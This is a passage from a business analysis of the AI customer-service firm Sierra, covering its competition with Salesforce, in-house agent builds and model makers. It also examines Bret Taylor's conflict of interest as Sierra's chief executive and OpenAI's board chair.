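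Salesforce is the competitor best placed to push prices down. Its revenue in the quarter to October was $11.6 billion, so it takes in as much as Sierra's ARR about every three days. Many large companies already keep their customer records in its software. Salesforce could include an agent in a larger contract at a low price and make its profit elsewhere, which Sierra can't do because it has little else to sell.

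Buying Fin fills a gap in what Salesforce offers. Everest Group considers Agentforce powerful but slow to set up, because the customer has to build so much, while Fin works soon after installation and also runs on competitors' help desks. Salesforce says Fin especially suits small and medium businesses, so the immediate threat is to companies that sell to them. Other established firms have also bought agent companies. NICE, which makes call center software, acquired Cognigy.

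Salesforce now has to make its acquisitions work together. It owns two service agents that can do the same job and two competing help desks, and these products charge in different ways. Fin's customers may wonder how long Salesforce will support an agent that runs on Zendesk, and Fin's engineers may leave. Growth in the rest of Salesforce is also slow. Total revenue rose 13% in the latest quarter, but only about 8% without Informatica, a data company it bought.

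Salesforce has not stopped Sierra so far, which is the best reason to doubt that it will. Sierra grew from $20 million to $400 million of ARR while Agentforce had a larger sales force and far more existing customers. Still, Agentforce added about $800 million of ARR in the year to April, twice Sierra's present total, though some of that came from agents that do other work, such as sales. Both companies can grow quickly while people still do most service work. They would take more business from each other later, when Sierra's investors need its ARR to climb from $3 billion to $9 billion.

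Sierra and Salesforce are also moving into each other's markets. Horizon, Sierra's product for calls and messages over several weeks, competes for sales work that companies manage in Salesforce. According to Sacra, Sierra's president of field operations, Eric Eyken-Sluyters, came from Salesforce's Agentforce organization. But Sierra's agents often need to read and change records in a customer's existing systems, including Salesforce's. If Salesforce made that access slower or more expensive, Sierra's customers would have to decide which supplier mattered more to them.

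### Customers that build their own agents

Anyone can buy access to the language models in Sierra's agents, so a large company could hire engineers and build its own agent. As a hypothetical example of when this would save money, suppose computing costs $0.50 per resolution, Sierra charges $1.50, and the company needs 25 engineers at $300,000 each to build and maintain the agent.

| Resolutions a year | Cost with Sierra | Cost of building |
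|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1.5 million | $8 million |
| 7.5 million | $11.25 million | $11.25 million |
| 20 million | $30 million | $17.5 million |

The engineers cost about the same however many requests the agent handles, so building one in-house makes sense only for the largest companies. The case for Sierra's price depends most on these customers. Even without leaving, a bank with 20 million resolutions could show Sierra this calculation and ask for a discount.

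Companies have good reasons not to build their own agent. The 25 engineers would have to keep updating and testing it, work that Sierra spreads over hundreds of customers. A company also can't easily hire 25 people who have done this before. But coding agents are making software cheaper to write, and Sierra's own tool, Ghostwriter, shows how much of the work of building a service agent can already be done by AI. A rival or a model maker could sell a similar tool to companies that want to run the resulting agent themselves.

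### Model makers and Taylor's two roles

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supply models to Sierra and also sell directly to businesses. Any of them could offer a finished customer service agent and pay only its own computing costs for the model, while Sierra pays a price that includes the supplier's profit.

Investors in older software companies already seem worried about this. Shares in ServiceNow and Salesforce fell again in the autumn after a late summer rally. The Information's *ServiceNow Builds an AI Weapon to Target Salesforce Customers* suggested that one reason was Anthropic's expansion from coding into tools for legal, finance, human resources and sales work. The fall may also have had other causes, and none of those tools handles customer calls for retailers. Still, Anthropic's expansion is evidence that a model maker will sell applications when it sees a large enough market.

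Sierra's defense is that it isn't tied to one model supplier. If OpenAI raised its prices or favored its own service agent, Sierra could move much of its traffic elsewhere. A model maker would find it awkward to offer its customers rivals' models in the same way. Sierra would be more vulnerable if one supplier had by far the best model and kept it for its own agents.

Taylor is both Sierra's chief executive and the chair of OpenAI's board. Reuters noted in 2024 that he had played down the competition between the two companies. Their businesses were easier to tell apart then, when OpenAI mainly developed general models and Sierra answered customers' questions about products such as shoes and satellite radio. As model makers sell more finished products for particular business tasks, their plans overlap more with Sierra's.

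As a director of OpenAI, Taylor has a duty to act in its interests, and as Sierra's chief executive he has the same duty to Sierra. These duties could conflict if OpenAI's board discussed whether to launch a customer service agent. A launch might be good for OpenAI and bad for Sierra, and Taylor would learn a potential competitor's plans just by hearing the discussion.

The standard safeguard is recusal, in which a director with a conflict of interest leaves the meeting and doesn't vote. It works well for narrow decisions, such as the terms of a contract between OpenAI and Sierra, but less well for broad ones. The price OpenAI charges for its models, the kinds of business customer it pursues and the products it builds first all affect Sierra. If Taylor stayed out of every such discussion, OpenAI would often be without its chair on important questions. If he took part in the general ones,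 someone would have to decide at what point the conflict required him to leave.

Sierra also faces a conflict of interest when it chooses models, because sending more work to OpenAI would increase the revenue of a company Taylor chairs, even if another supplier's model were cheaper or better. Sierra's engineers can compare models on the same tests, which makes favoritism easier to detect inside the company, but customers don't see those comparisons. OpenAI's competitors might also hesitate to tell Sierra about unreleased models.

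Sierra's investors may consider the OpenAI role an advantage on balance. It gives Taylor an unusually good understanding of how quickly models are improving, and it probably makes the heads of large companies more willing to listen to Sierra. But it also takes some of his time, and a dispute between the two companies could force him to give up one position. If he left Sierra, investors who paid partly for the founders would lose some of what they paid for.
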